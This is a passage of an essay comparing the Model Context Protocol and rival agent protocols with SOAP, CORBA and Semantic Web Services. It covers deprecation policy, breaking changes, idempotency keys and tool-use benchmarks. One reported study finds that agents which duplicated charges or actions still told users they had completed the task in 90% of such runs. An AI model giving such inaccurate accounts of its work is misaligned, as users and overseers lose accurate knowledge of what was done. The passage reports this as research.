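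MCP's maintainers now require more than Henning's second rule did. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a working group must sponsor a proposal before its formal review, and the core maintainers accept it only if it has a working prototype that reviewers can run, not just pseudocode. For a change in how the protocol behaves, the author must then finish a reference implementation and supply an automated test, with a file that links every "must" and "should" in the proposal to a check or to a stated reason for not having one. The maintainers also use the test suite to grade the official libraries. If the OMG had set these requirements, it could hardly have published standards that nobody could build.

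But the test requirement dates only from a March 2026 proposal, after four versions of the protocol had come out. Passing a test also doesn't mean that a design is good. The old sessions worked in the official libraries, and problems appeared only when busy services ran many copies of a server. Henning's third rule is meant to catch this kind of fault.

MCP's process follows the third rule least. A prototype doesn't need to be production quality, and nobody has to run a proposal in several real projects before it enters the core. The maintainers do recommend making a new idea an extension "where its shape allows", but they don't require it. Clients and servers can adopt or ignore extensions, and an extension needs a second approval to go from beta to stable.

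The index of accepted and finished proposals lists 44, dated from April 2025 to September 2026. The maintainers class 31 as changes to the standard (though a few of these concern governance), four as extensions and nine as changes to procedure. Most amend the same document, so together they are a much smaller burden than 44 WS-* specifications would be.

### Dropping features

The clearest contrast with the earlier schemes may be that MCP's maintainers are trying to remove features. In April, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) proposed retiring the three features that the core contributors judged to have the least adoption relative to their complexity. The July version marks all three as deprecated.

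| Feature | What it let a server do | Van Gent's case against it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | Learn which folders it should work in | Few clients offered it, and servers were free to ignore it | Pass the folder as a tool's argument |
| Sampling | Ask the host's model to write something | Hard to build, since it needs a person's approval and rules for choosing a model; few clients did | The server calls a model provider itself |
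| Logging | Send its log messages through MCP | Ordinary logging tools do this better | Standard error output, or OpenTelemetry |

Sampling had been in MCP from the start, and the maintainers expanded it through a proposal of 30 September 2025 that added tool calls. Less than seven months later, Van Gent proposed dropping it. He gives the added tool support as one reason so few clients implemented sampling. If the maintainers had applied Henning's third rule in 2024, they might never have included it. Henning complained that the OMG kept its useless services and that they confused customers.

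Under the deprecation policy, a feature stays for at least twelve months after the version that marks it as deprecated, so these three can be removed no earlier than 28 July 2027 (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days if attackers are exploiting a feature. They wrote the policy partly because companies with large MCP systems had called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt". Low use is one permitted reason for dropping a feature, but the project has no shared usage data, according to Model Context Protocol's policy document, so for now the library maintainers have to vouch that use is low. No feature has yet gone through the whole procedure. The promise that nothing breaks is also limited, because the Python library's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, guarantees the old behaviour only for connections that use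 the November 2025 version or an earlier one.

MCP is still acquiring the kinds of ambiguity that Lacey made fun of. A tool can return its result as ordinary content, structured data, or both. In the roadmap of 16 November, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that this has confused client and server developers and led them to implement results differently, and the maintainers plan to redesign it. They also worry about ending up with three ways to tell a client that the server isn't done yet. Authorisation takes up most of the time developers spend connecting to MCP, according to the July release announcement. The next version is due on 30 March 2027 instead of December 2026, and after that the maintainers plan one every six months.

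### Rival agent protocols

MCP connects an AI application to tools. Other protocols connect agents to each other, to shops or to code editors, and there are a lot of them. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists several:

- A2A (Agent2Agent), from Google, for agents that hand work to other agents.
- ARD (Agentic Resource Discovery), by people at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, for finding services.
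- ACP, which may mean IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Client Protocol for code editors, or the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe.
- AGNTCY, originally from Cisco, for discovery and identity.
- Agent Network Protocol, a further set of agent standards.
- AGTP, a proposal to move agents' traffic off HTTP altogether.

David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations were in a "land grab", each trying to claim a position early. The protocols called ACP recall the two WS reliable messaging specifications because they share initials, but they mostly do different jobs, whereas the two WS specifications covered the same subject.

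IBM's ACP did much the same as Google's A2A, and it merged into A2A in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Google had launched A2A that April and given it to the Linux Foundation. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send it tasks. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps. In August 2026 A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Having Anthropic's and Google's protocols in the same foundation is a better start than CORBA and DCOM had.

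AGNTCY and A2A did not merge. AGNTCY joined the Linux Foundation in July 2025, when A2A was already there, and The Letter Two's *Linux Foundation Takes Charge of AGNTCY* (2025) predicted that the foundation would stay neutral and let the two coexist.

Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, measured adoption by GitHub stars, package downloads and developer activity as of 19 November. He found that tool access has largely converged on MCP and communication between agents on A2A, while identity has many competing schemes and no clear winner. The specifications with the most announcements were often not the ones people used. Edwards runs two identity companies, so he has a reason to describe that layer as unsettled, but no obvious motive to overstate the adoption of MCP or A2A. His finding counts against Simon's forecast of fragmentation, at least for the basic protocols,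 but doesn't rule out private additions on top of them.

Henning would probably have been wary of the merger, since he traced much of CORBA's bulk to merged drafts. Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, supports several ways to carry the same message. SOAP also allowed several, but SOAP Guy admits that nobody used the others. Version 1.0 also broke existing programs. For example, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the status "working" changed to "TASK_STATE_WORKING", so every program that looked for the old word needs a change.

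MCP and A2A are also becoming more alike. MCP's Tasks extension has a "working" status as well, and both protocols now let a caller hand over a long job and follow its progress. A company that wants to offer an overnight data migration to other firms' agents could present it as a tool with a task or as an agent with a task, and may end up supporting both.

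## What happens when a service changes

Nelson Minar, who had worked on Google's SOAP APIs for web search and advertising, wrote that he would never choose SOAP and WSDL again. He blamed SOAP's strict types more than its bulk. A programmer could generate a client from the WSDL file and call it in two lines of code, which worked for toy programs. In serious use, he wrote, toolkits could not reliably pass a number from one programming language to another, let alone a date or an array. When a service's operator changed a type, clients built from the old WSDL file broke.

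### How a generated client freezes the contract

A programmer at a brokerage would run a generator over the quote company's WSDL file. The generator wrote a class, often called a proxy, which looked roughly like this:

```
class StockQuoteService {
  float GetLastTradePrice(String tickerSymbol) {
    // build the XML request, send it,
    // read the <price> element as a float
  }
}
```

The compiler built this class into the brokerage's program, which never needed to read the WSDL file again. The rest of the program could call the service like a local procedure, and the compiler caught wrong types before the program ran. But the class kept the names and types from the day it was generated. When the quote company published a new WSDL file, the brokerage's program stayed the same until a programmer generated the class again, repaired whatever no longer compiled, and released a new version.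 With 500 customers, the quote company depended on a programmer at each one to do this.

Minar's trouble with numbers fits Wolter's 2001 warning that toolkits supported different data types, so a function that worked with one toolkit might not work with another. The problem hasn't entirely gone away. MCP lets a server have certain inputs copied into HTTP headers, but Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) restricts whole numbers there to the range that JavaScript can represent exactly, and rules out decimals.

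Minar described clients that broke when a service began to accept 64-bit integers as well as 32-bit ones, or when an input became optional. In principle, neither change should matter, because an old client's messages remain valid. Changes to replies are riskier, because a client that expects a 32-bit number can misread a larger one. Minar preferred services whose clients make few assumptions. His favourite client, for the photo site Flickr, handled more than 100 operations in 48 lines of code. Still, he thought SOAP had neither hurt nor helped the adoption of the APIs he worked on, so brittleness better explains the problems SOAP caused its users than why newcomers avoided it.

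### The stock-quote service changes

An MCP tool also has a typed schema, but the model reads it when it uses the tool. Suppose the brokerage generated its SOAP client in January, while an MCP host fetches the same company's tool list at 12:00 and caches it for five minutes. The company changes its service at 12:02, and someone asks for Disney's share price at 12:03.

| Change at 12:02 | Generated SOAP client | MCP host at 12:03, old list | MCP host after 12:05, new list |
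|---|---|---|---|
| `currency` becomes a required input | Fails until a programmer rebuilds it | First call fails, then the model adds the currency | Works |
| `GetLastTradePrice` becomes `GetQuote` | Fails until a programmer rebuilds it | Fails unless the host fetches the list again | Works |
| Prices switch from dollars to cents, with no change to the schema or description | Reads 3,450 cents as $3,450 | Same mistake | Same mistake |

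When a stock-quote service starts requiring a currency field, a SOAP client that still sends only the ticker symbol gets an error, which ends up in a log for a programmer to find. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) call fails in the same way, but MCP classes a missing input as a tool execution error, which clients should pass to the model. The model then adds "EUR" if the user wants euros and calls again. If the user never mentioned a currency, the model may guess wrong.

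The renamed operation is harder for the host to handle than it looks. Calling the old name produces a protocol error, a type of error that models are less likely to be able to fix. Clients may show the error to the model but don't have to, and showing it wouldn't help much because the model's context still contains only the old name. The host has to fetch the tool list again. Model Context Protocol's caching rules allow it to do this early after an unexpected error, but don't require it to, so a host that doesn't will keep failing until 12:05. An operator can shorten that interval by sending change notifications to clients that keep a connection open, or by setting a shorter lifetime for the cached list. The default lifetime in the official Python library is zero, but Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* lets clients ignore the value.

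Neither detects the change to cents. The SOAP client receives 3450, which is a valid float, and the brokerage values 300 Disney shares at $1,035,000 when they are worth $10,350. The MCP host checks the reply against the output schema, finds a number as expected and passes it on. The tool's description still gives the unit as US dollars, so the model makes the same mistake. No error prompts the host to fetch the tool list again, and the new list would contain the same incorrect description.

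If the company had at least edited the description to say "in US cents", a model with the new list could have converted the price correctly, whereas the SOAP client can't interpret prose. A model may also know that Disney shares don't trade at thousands of dollars, but it has no such knowledge of an obscure company. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Kraishan injected faults into tools and found that agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

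It is safer for the company to break the old clients on purpose. MCP's caching rules changed in this way while they were still a draft. The lifetime of a list was first given in seconds in a field called `ttl`, then in milliseconds in a field called `ttlMs`. mcpkit's *List TTL Migration* explains to users of that MCP library that old code stops compiling after the change. Had the name stayed the same, a one-minute lifetime of 60 would have become 60 milliseconds without anyone noticing. If the quote company renamed `price` to `priceInCents`, the SOAP client would fail immediately and the model would see the unit in the reply.

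### How agents cope with changing tools

MCP servers change a lot. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest versions, operators had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The study also tested remote servers weekly for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Simon's complaint that operators can change tools without giving them a new version number also applies to MCP's public registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the registry doesn't version tool definitions, and that 40.6% of servers with several registered versions had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier.

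Liu and colleagues measured the effect on agents by having a language model act as the developer of 123 servers with 1,272 tools. In each round it made one kind of change to a server, such as adding a tool, rewriting a description or tightening an input. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with the versions produced after three and five rounds, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. After five rounds, GPT-5.4's score had fallen from 7.23 to 6.24 (13.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18 (14.4%), while Claude Opus 4.6's had fallen only about 5%. All three models have since had stronger successors.

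The models hardly ever failed the way a SOAP client would. Calls with invalid names or inputs did not increase significantly, but planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%. In one task, the model had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted a city or a station code, and the model got a perfect score by asking for all trains between the two cities. A revised description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The model then looked up the codes and searched only one pair of stations, so it missed the other trains even though all its calls were valid.

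These scores aren't purely a measure of change, though, because a model in this test starts each task with no memory of the earlier tools. A lower score means that the new set of tools is harder to use. Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points, and rewriting a description lowered them by 0.81, while removing tools or inputs made little difference. Liu and colleagues also ran models on 50 older versions of real servers, where scores were 4% to 12% lower than on the current versions, so the developers' updates seem to have helped.

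*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tests models with outdated examples in descriptions, renamed inputs and extra tools that resemble the right one. A repair layer checks calls against the schema and has invalid ones corrected. This design assumes that the tool's behavior stays the same, so it handles the new currency field and the renamed operation but not the switch to cents, which leaves every call valid.

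Even a fully compatible change can widen what an agent can do. *SchemaCaps* (2026) compared 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 MCP server packages and found 580 changes to a tool's inputs that kept every old call valid. Of these, 14.5% (roughly 84) widened what an agent could do, and two packages account for 62 of them. For example, a server for automating phones added inputs for local file paths to 37 tools. An administrator who had approved those tools earlier had not approved the new inputs.

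An agent can also lose the advantage of rereading if it reuses old calls. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when agents store the calls that worked last time, those records become outdated as soon as the API changes, and that developers rarely add version tracking to catch this. Scripts of the kind Ronacher recommends have the same problem. A script that a model wrote in January to call the quote service is as fixed as the brokerage's proxy, although a model can rewrite the script within minutes of an error.

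### Remote calls that fail halfway

In the cases so far, the service has always answered. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994), a paper from Sun Microsystems, argued that the more serious problems with remote calls arise when the service doesn't answer. It opposed the idea behind CORBA and its predecessors that a programmer should write a remote call exactly like a local one.

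Waldo and colleagues estimate that a remote call is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than a local one. A programmer who sees only `GetLastTradePrice("DIS")` may call it in a loop for 200 companies, and at 50 milliseconds a call the page takes ten seconds to load. Delay matters less to an agent, since a model often needs seconds to write a call.

Partial failure affects both programs and agents. When a local procedure crashes, the program around it usually crashes too, or the operating system can report what happened. On a network, one machine can fail while the others keep running, and the caller cannot tell a broken connection from a broken server. If no reply comes, the operation may have happened fully, partly, or not at all.

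Waldo and colleagues describe a programmer whose application adds work to a queue on another machine. The application keeps crashing because requests time out, so the programmer makes it retry until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but now the other machine processes some jobs two, three or four times. The queue can't remove the duplicates because nothing distinguishes a repeated request from a new one. Giving each request an identifier would fix this, but the interface is a standard and has no place for one. Waldo and colleagues conclude that a better implementation can't solve the problem, and that designers must ask of every operation what happens if the caller repeats it with the same inputs.

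SOAP's generated proxies hid the network in the way earlier critics had warned against. Coatta made a similar point in 2007, writing that web services, like CORBA, could not remove the difficulties of partial failure. MCP requests carry identifiers, but a repeated call gets a new one, so the server can't use them to recognize the repeat. The server must treat a closed connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, which may be before, during or after the operation.

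This matters more as agents take actions as well as look things up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's study of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, which found that tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

### How often agents do things twice

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures how agents handle lost replies. The agents used MCP or a plain function-calling loop to reach a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The sandbox injected faults into particular calls and recorded what actually happened. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the instructions normally asked for every action to happen exactly once.

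When a charge went through but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked the list of charges before retrying, and they charged twice in only 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models charged twice in 18%. But sometimes the original request was still on its way when the agent checked, so the list showed no charge, the agent sent a second request, and both arrived. In these cases, even the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network itself delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%, because the agent saw only an ordinary success.

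Better models can't fully solve this, as Li proves. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within a time T when its first request is lost. To do so, it must resend the request within T. Now suppose the first request instead takes effect after a delay δ, and the service's records lag by λ. If δ is longer than T + λ, the agent sees the same thing in both cases until it retries, so it retries in both. If T is five minutes and λ is two minutes, any first request that takes effect after more than seven minutes causes a duplicate.

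Waiting longer helps only at a price. Li ran agents with delays that varied between 40 seconds and two hours:

| Policy | Runs with every action done exactly once | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent left to itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Idempotency key on every action | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

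The queue lacked an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to an action and repeats on every retry so that the service carries out the action at most once. (Idempotent means safe to repeat.) In the main experiment, adding an optional key to every action that wasn't already safe to repeat cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs without special prompting. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new one for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

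Li also found that agents duplicated actions less often when they had no way to check whether an action had already gone through (13%) than when they had one (28% or more), because without a check they usually asked a simulated human operator. Software that automatically resent failed calls cut the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a user who was charged twice would probably not learn of it from the agent.

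### What MCP leaves to the application

The advice from AWS's *MCP went stateless* is that operators should make their tools idempotent, since clients will repeat broken calls. Looking up a share price already is. Buying shares isn't, unless the operator adds a key to the tool's inputs:

```
BuyShares(symbol: "DIS", shares: 300, orderKey: "k81")  ->  connection lost
BuyShares(symbol: "DIS", shares: 300, orderKey: "k81")  ->  "Bought 300 shares"
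```

The second reply is a copy of the one that got lost, and the customer owns 300 shares rather than 600. In *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS*, Akuma (2026) explains how to build this and notes that the protocol doesn't require it. His example server stores each reply under a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the caller, the tool and the key, and never stores the key. It saves the change and the reply in a single database transaction, so that neither can exist without the other. If a request repeats a key with the same inputs, the server returns the stored reply. If the inputs differ, it returns an error. The records expire after 15 minutes. That is long enough for his tools, which page through a dataset, but too short for a payment that a client retries the next morning.

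Host makers can't simply leave all this to operators. MCP defines no standard field for such a key, so each operator may give it a different name or leave it out, and hosts can't rely on an unknown server's annotations to learn which tools are safe to repeat. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* proposes that the agent's software compute the key itself:

```
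key = hash(agent, type of action, inputs, time bucket)
```

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines this with a check before each retry, but acknowledges that a small window for duplicates remains if the service doesn't support keys. With ten-minute time buckets, an order at 12:09 and its retry at 12:11 get different keys, so the customer may buy twice. A customer who deliberately places the same order at 12:01 and 12:04 gets only one. Li suggests that the host fix one key for each intended action and restore it if the model changes it on a retry. The host must then know whether a second identical order is a retry or a new order, and often only the user can say.

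## Whether a program can use a service it has never seen

An order key helps only a caller that knows which tool places orders. Under SOAP, that knowledge came from a programmer who had read the documentation, because a WSDL file described the format of a service's messages but not their meaning. In the 2000s, one group of researchers tried to express the meanings in formal logic, and some web architects wanted every reply to list the actions a client could take next. Neither idea was widely adopted. Language models can read the documentation themselves, and researchers have begun to measure how well they can use a service after doing so.

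### What a WSDL file leaves out

Amazon published a WSDL file for its product database, but programmers also needed its tutorials and sample programs to use the file properly, as Martin, Paolucci and colleagues explain in *Bringing Semantics to Web Services*. Every input and output in the file had the type string, so an operation that searched by a book's author looked almost the same to a program as one that searched by a camcorder's model number. Every search also returned the same structure, `Details`. The client's programmer had to know that an item was a book if its `Authors` field had a value and a film if `Directors` did.

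Stricter types would have helped only a little. Martin and colleagues imagine two services that each take a region and return the names of wines. One lists wines made there, and the other lists wines sold there. For Norway, the first list would be short and the second long, yet the two services have the same input and output types. According to a related proposal to W3C, a WSDL file also doesn't show what a service changes in the world.

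In *We've Seen This Before*, Simon Griffiths, who saw the SOAP era from inside large companies, explains that a strict schema can reject an invalid message but doesn't specify whether a field called `status` means the current state of the business, the last step completed or the result of a check. That information was in project documents and in the memories of long-serving staff. He also recalls a customer API that architects should have designed for the whole company, but whose fields and order of calls suited the two systems it first connected.

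Some of the missing meaning was written down, as in Amazon's tutorials, but only in prose that no program of the time could use. A program that reads English well can use the tutorials, but it can't recover the rest, which was never written down.

Publishers could have supplied much of the missing meaning with little effort, but most hadn't. *An analysis of frequent ways of making undiscoverable Web Service descriptions* (Rodriguez, Crasso and colleagues, 2010) examined 391 public WSDL files and found ambiguous or meaningless names in 82% of them. In 69%, the comments were missing or too hard to understand. One file, for a converter of units of force, declared its single operation three times, contained no comments, and called part of the reply "Body". Rodriguez and colleagues then corrected all the files by hand, which took 15 minutes per file, or about 98 hours in all. Afterwards, a keyword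 search engine was better at finding the relevant services.

### Meaning in formal logic

The research programme called Semantic Web Services set out to give programs descriptions they could reason about. Its two main frameworks reached W3C as proposals. Martin, Burstein and colleagues (2004) submitted *OWL-S* in November 2004, and de Bruijn, Bussler and colleagues (2005) submitted *Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO)* the following June. Both describe a service by its inputs, its outputs, its preconditions (what must be true before a call) and its effects (what the call changes). For an online bookshop, these might be:

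- *Inputs:* the title and author of a book.
- *Output:* a confirmation of the order.
- *Precondition:* the buyer has a valid credit card.
- *Effects:* the shop charges the card, and the book changes owner.

The terms come from an ontology, a formal vocabulary that records how concepts relate, for instance that every sedan is a car. OWL-S has three parts. The profile advertises what the service does, the process model gives the order of its steps, and the grounding connects both to the messages in the WSDL file. WSMO also describes the user's goals and adds mediators, components that reconcile differences. According to *Contemporary Semantic Web Service Frameworks* (2012), these differences can be in vocabulary, in the order of steps or in how two services communicate.

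A program called a matchmaker could then compare what a requester wanted with what providers advertised. Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues (2002), in *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities*, built one on DAML-S, the forerunner of OWL-S, and explained it with a small ontology of vehicles:

```
Vehicle
  Bus
  Car
    Sedan
    Station wagon
    SUV
```

In their example, a requester has a price and wants a sedan, and a dealer advertises a service that takes a price and returns a car. The word "sedan" appears nowhere in the dealer's advertisement, so a keyword search for it would find nothing. The matchmaker checks how the two concepts relate and assigns one of four degrees:

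| Requester wants | Provider advertises | Degree of match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan | Car | Exact | Sedan is directly below car, and the matchmaker assumes that a provider who advertises cars offers every type directly below |
| Sedan | Vehicle | Plug in | The provider probably offers some cars, but perhaps not sedans |
| Car | Station wagon | Subsumes | The provider offers only some of what the requester wants |
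| Sedan | Bus | Fail | Neither concept includes the other |

Two identical concepts also count as an exact match. When a request has several outputs, the overall degree of match is that of the weakest one. Inputs are matched in the opposite direction, because the requester must be able to supply everything the service needs. If the dealer also required a driving licence number and the requester offered only a price, the match would fail. The matchmaker ranks providers by how well their outputs match and uses the inputs to break ties.

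In the sedan example, a service that takes a price and returns the cars that an insurer values at that amount would also be an exact match, although it sells nothing. Evan Wallace, an engineer at the US standards agency NIST, asked about such false positives in an email that Paolucci quoted in a reply. Wallace asked whether the group planned more detailed ontologies or was waiting for an accepted language for preconditions and effects. Klusch, Fries and Sycara's *OWLS-MX* describes a matchmaker that compared the words in the descriptions when the logic found no match. This gave significantly better results than logic alone.

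Martin and colleagues got a client to use Amazon's service without code written for that interface. First, a tool converted Amazon's WSDL file into a partial OWL-S description. Then people added the meaning of each input and the order of the operations (log in, search, add to the basket). From this, the client could work out, for example, that it needed an author and a title to get a book's ISBN. The method still needed someone who understood Amazon's service to describe it, just as programmers had needed to understand a service to write client code for it.

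That effort is the usual explanation for why so few descriptions existed. *Semantic Description of Web Services* (2013) identifies the difficulty of obtaining them, along with a lack of freely offered services, as the main limitation of the approach. Creating the vocabulary also took a lot of work. Martin and colleagues note that a list with a separate service type for each kind of translation would need up to 900 entries for 30 languages. They suggest a single type, "translation", with a source and a target language, but providers would then have to agree on that scheme. Early adopters also had little to gain, because a bookseller who published an OWL-S description in 2004 would have found hardly any programs to read it, and a programmer who wrote such a program would have found hardly any descriptions.

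Polleres and colleagues say work on both frameworks ended around 2008. American and European public funds had paid for much of the research, but WSMO's reference software never got far beyond a prototype because it had too few descriptions to work with.

### Links in place of documentation

Roy Fielding, who defined REST in his doctoral thesis, thought instead that a client should need no prior knowledge except one starting address and some standard formats, and should then choose among options that the server sends (Strehle 2008, *REST APIs must be hypertext-driven*). In October 2008 he complained on his blog that many APIs labeled REST didn't deserve the name. *REST APIs Must be Hypertext-driven* (Tilkov 2008) quotes him as saying that an API that isn't driven by hypertext "cannot be RESTful and cannot be a REST API."

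A stock-quote service built this way might answer:

```
{"symbol": "DIS", "price": 34.5,
 "links": [
   {"rel": "price-history", "href": "/stocks/DIS/history"},
   {"rel": "place-order",   "href": "/orders?symbol=DIS"}
 ]}
```

The client doesn't need to know the address for orders in advance. If the company moves orders to `/v2/orders`, a client that follows the link still works, while one with the old address written into its code breaks. People use websites in the same way, as when someone who has never visited an online bookshop reads "Add to basket" and clicks.

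A program can follow the link `place-order`, but it has to know what placing an order is and whether its user wants one. *Hypermedia Clients*, an essay from the makers of the web library htmx, argues that HTML works so well because a browser turns it into something a person can operate. Erik Wilde wrote on a W3C mailing list in 2012 that labels are enough when people make the choices, but that when machines do, an API also needs a description of its data and interactions. In *But I Like Docs, Roy!* (2008), the programmer autarch replied that Fielding's idea was fine in theory but needed a "sufficiently smart client". The blog post *Roy Fielding’s REST dissertation* likewise sees no way to write a client for a specific API without building in some knowledge of it.

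Since nobody had such a client, most developers ignored the rule. Lane, the API Evangelist, says that human developers would rather read the documentation and hardcode the calls. Leonard Richardson ranked web APIs by how closely they follow Fielding's ideas. APIs that have separate addresses and use HTTP's methods correctly reach level 2, and those that also include links like those above reach level 3. In htmx's *An interview with Leonard Richardson*, he agrees that most APIs stayed at level 2.

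Commercial incentives also played a part. Mike Amundsen, who has written two books on hypermedia (the general name for this kind of linking), told htmx that Richardson had helped build a successful system of this type for public libraries. Libraries gain from making it easier to lend to one another, whereas most businesses put up barriers and hoard assets, which is close to Sinofsky's point about Workday.

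In June 2025, on another W3C mailing list, Rigel (2025) suggested a language model as the missing client. He had in mind a demonstration in which a model completes a task through a fully self-describing REST service with no prior knowledge of its API. MCP usually gives the host a flat list of tools at the start, so it isn't hypermedia in Fielding's sense. But the list has the same purpose, and both approaches need a client that can read descriptions of the available actions and choose among them.

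### What the model takes over

Polleres and colleagues compare the three generations job by job:

| Job | SOAP and WSDL | OWL-S and WSMO | MCP and similar protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a service | Grammar of the messages, optional comments | Preconditions and effects in logic | Ordinary language and a schema |
| Find one | A person searches a registry | A matchmaker compares goal and advertisement | A model picks from a fixed list |
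| Combine several | A person writes a workflow | A planning program builds one | A model decides call by call |
| Reconcile formats | A person writes conversion rules | Mediators apply declared rules | A model converts as it goes |

The approach in the right-hand column requires little work from the provider, since a paragraph of English takes minutes to write and needs no agreed ontology. The two wine services have the same schemas, but anything that understands the words can tell "wines on sale in a region" from "wines produced in a region." Logic could also have expressed this distinction, but both providers would have had to accept a vocabulary that defined sale and production.

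The drawback is the ambiguity that Polleres and colleagues object to. Experiments are needed to determine whether models handle it well enough in practice.

### Tests on real MCP servers

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger experiments, tested models on 1,000 tasks using 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. It comes mostly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. The requests never name a server or a tool. For each task, the model is given about 15 tools. It needs about four of them, and the rest are plausible distractors. Nearly all the tasks (98.6%) require at least two servers. A second language model marks the final answer against a list of facts, giving half marks for partly correct ones, and the answer passes if it scores at least 75%.

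In a sample task on Scale AI's leaderboard page, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman about controls on advertising, and the start date and locality of their company's advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate. The user doesn't say where the company keeps its campaign records. GLM 4.5 found the paper, searched for campaigns in a database that held only construction company data, and reported that it couldn't find any. It got two of the five facts and failed. GPT-5 found the records in Notion, a service for notes and databases, and noticed that three campaigns had tied for first place.

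Scores have risen quickly. Under the scoring rules that Scale AI adopted in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 69.8% of the tasks, 4.6 passed 76.8%, 4.7 passed 79.1%, 4.8 passed 82.2% and 5 passed 85.8%, though not all at the same reasoning setting. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has the highest score, 88.1%, but it is effectively tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2%, because the margins of error are about two points. Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* reported launch scores of 44.5% for GPT-5 and 7.2% for GPT-4o, under stricter rules. Those who think the model is the reader that WSDL lacked predicted this kind of improvement.

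Passing a task on MCP-Atlas doesn't quite prove that a model can use a service it has never seen. The servers include GitHub, Slack and Notion, whose documentation has been widely available on the web for years. Half of the tasks are public. GPT-5.4 passed 75.4% of the public tasks and 70.6% of all tasks, which means it passed about 65.8% of the private ones. Nineteen of the 20 models in the paper did better on the public tasks. Those tasks may be a little easier, or some of them may have been in the models' training data.

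The marking adds some uncertainty. Bandi and colleagues had three different models mark every answer, and a model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the marker. Marking in other tests may be less reliable. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study by Bhat and colleagues in which automatic and human marking differed 18.5% of the time across four families of tool-calling tests.

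Less public services seem to be harder for agents to use. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested agents on personal applications, where the tools act on one user's own accounts and data. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on average under 50% of the checkpoints in each task. The same model scores 59.5% on MCP-Atlas, but the two tests use different scoring methods, and the model has had stronger successors. *MCP-Persona* also had to simulate the applications. A simulation built only from the documentation matched the real tools' behaviour significantly less well than the paper's own method did, which suggests that a model with only the documentation will also find that some tools behave in ways it did not expect.

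Models rarely fail on MCP-Atlas because they choose the wrong tool. An automatic diagnosis of about 6,900 failures attributed 9.0% to a wrong tool, 6.9% to malformed inputs and 10.5% to not using any tool. For Claude Opus 4.7, wrong tools caused 1.7% of failures, or about four of every 1,000 tasks it attempted. Across all models, 63.3% of failures involved understanding the task, deciding when to stop or interpreting the results. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early in 36.3% of its failures. Opus 4.7 almost never stopped too early, but it drew a faulty conclusion from good results in 25.0% of its failures.

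### Similar tools and thin descriptions

MCP-Atlas shows a model at most 37 tools, and someone has already checked that they work. A universal layer would offer many thousands, including dozens that do nearly the same job. How much this matters depends on what the extra tools look like. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) measured how often the right tool was chosen from lists of different lengths:

| Tools on the list | Extra tools picked at random | Extra tools chosen for similarity |
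|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 69.75% |

Adding four unrelated tools made almost no difference, but adding four similar ones lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Even when the model chose the right tool, it filled in the inputs less accurately if the list contained similar tools. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) also identifies easily confused options as the main reason that selection gets worse as a collection grows. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), growing a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy. Similar tools, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, could crowd out the right one.

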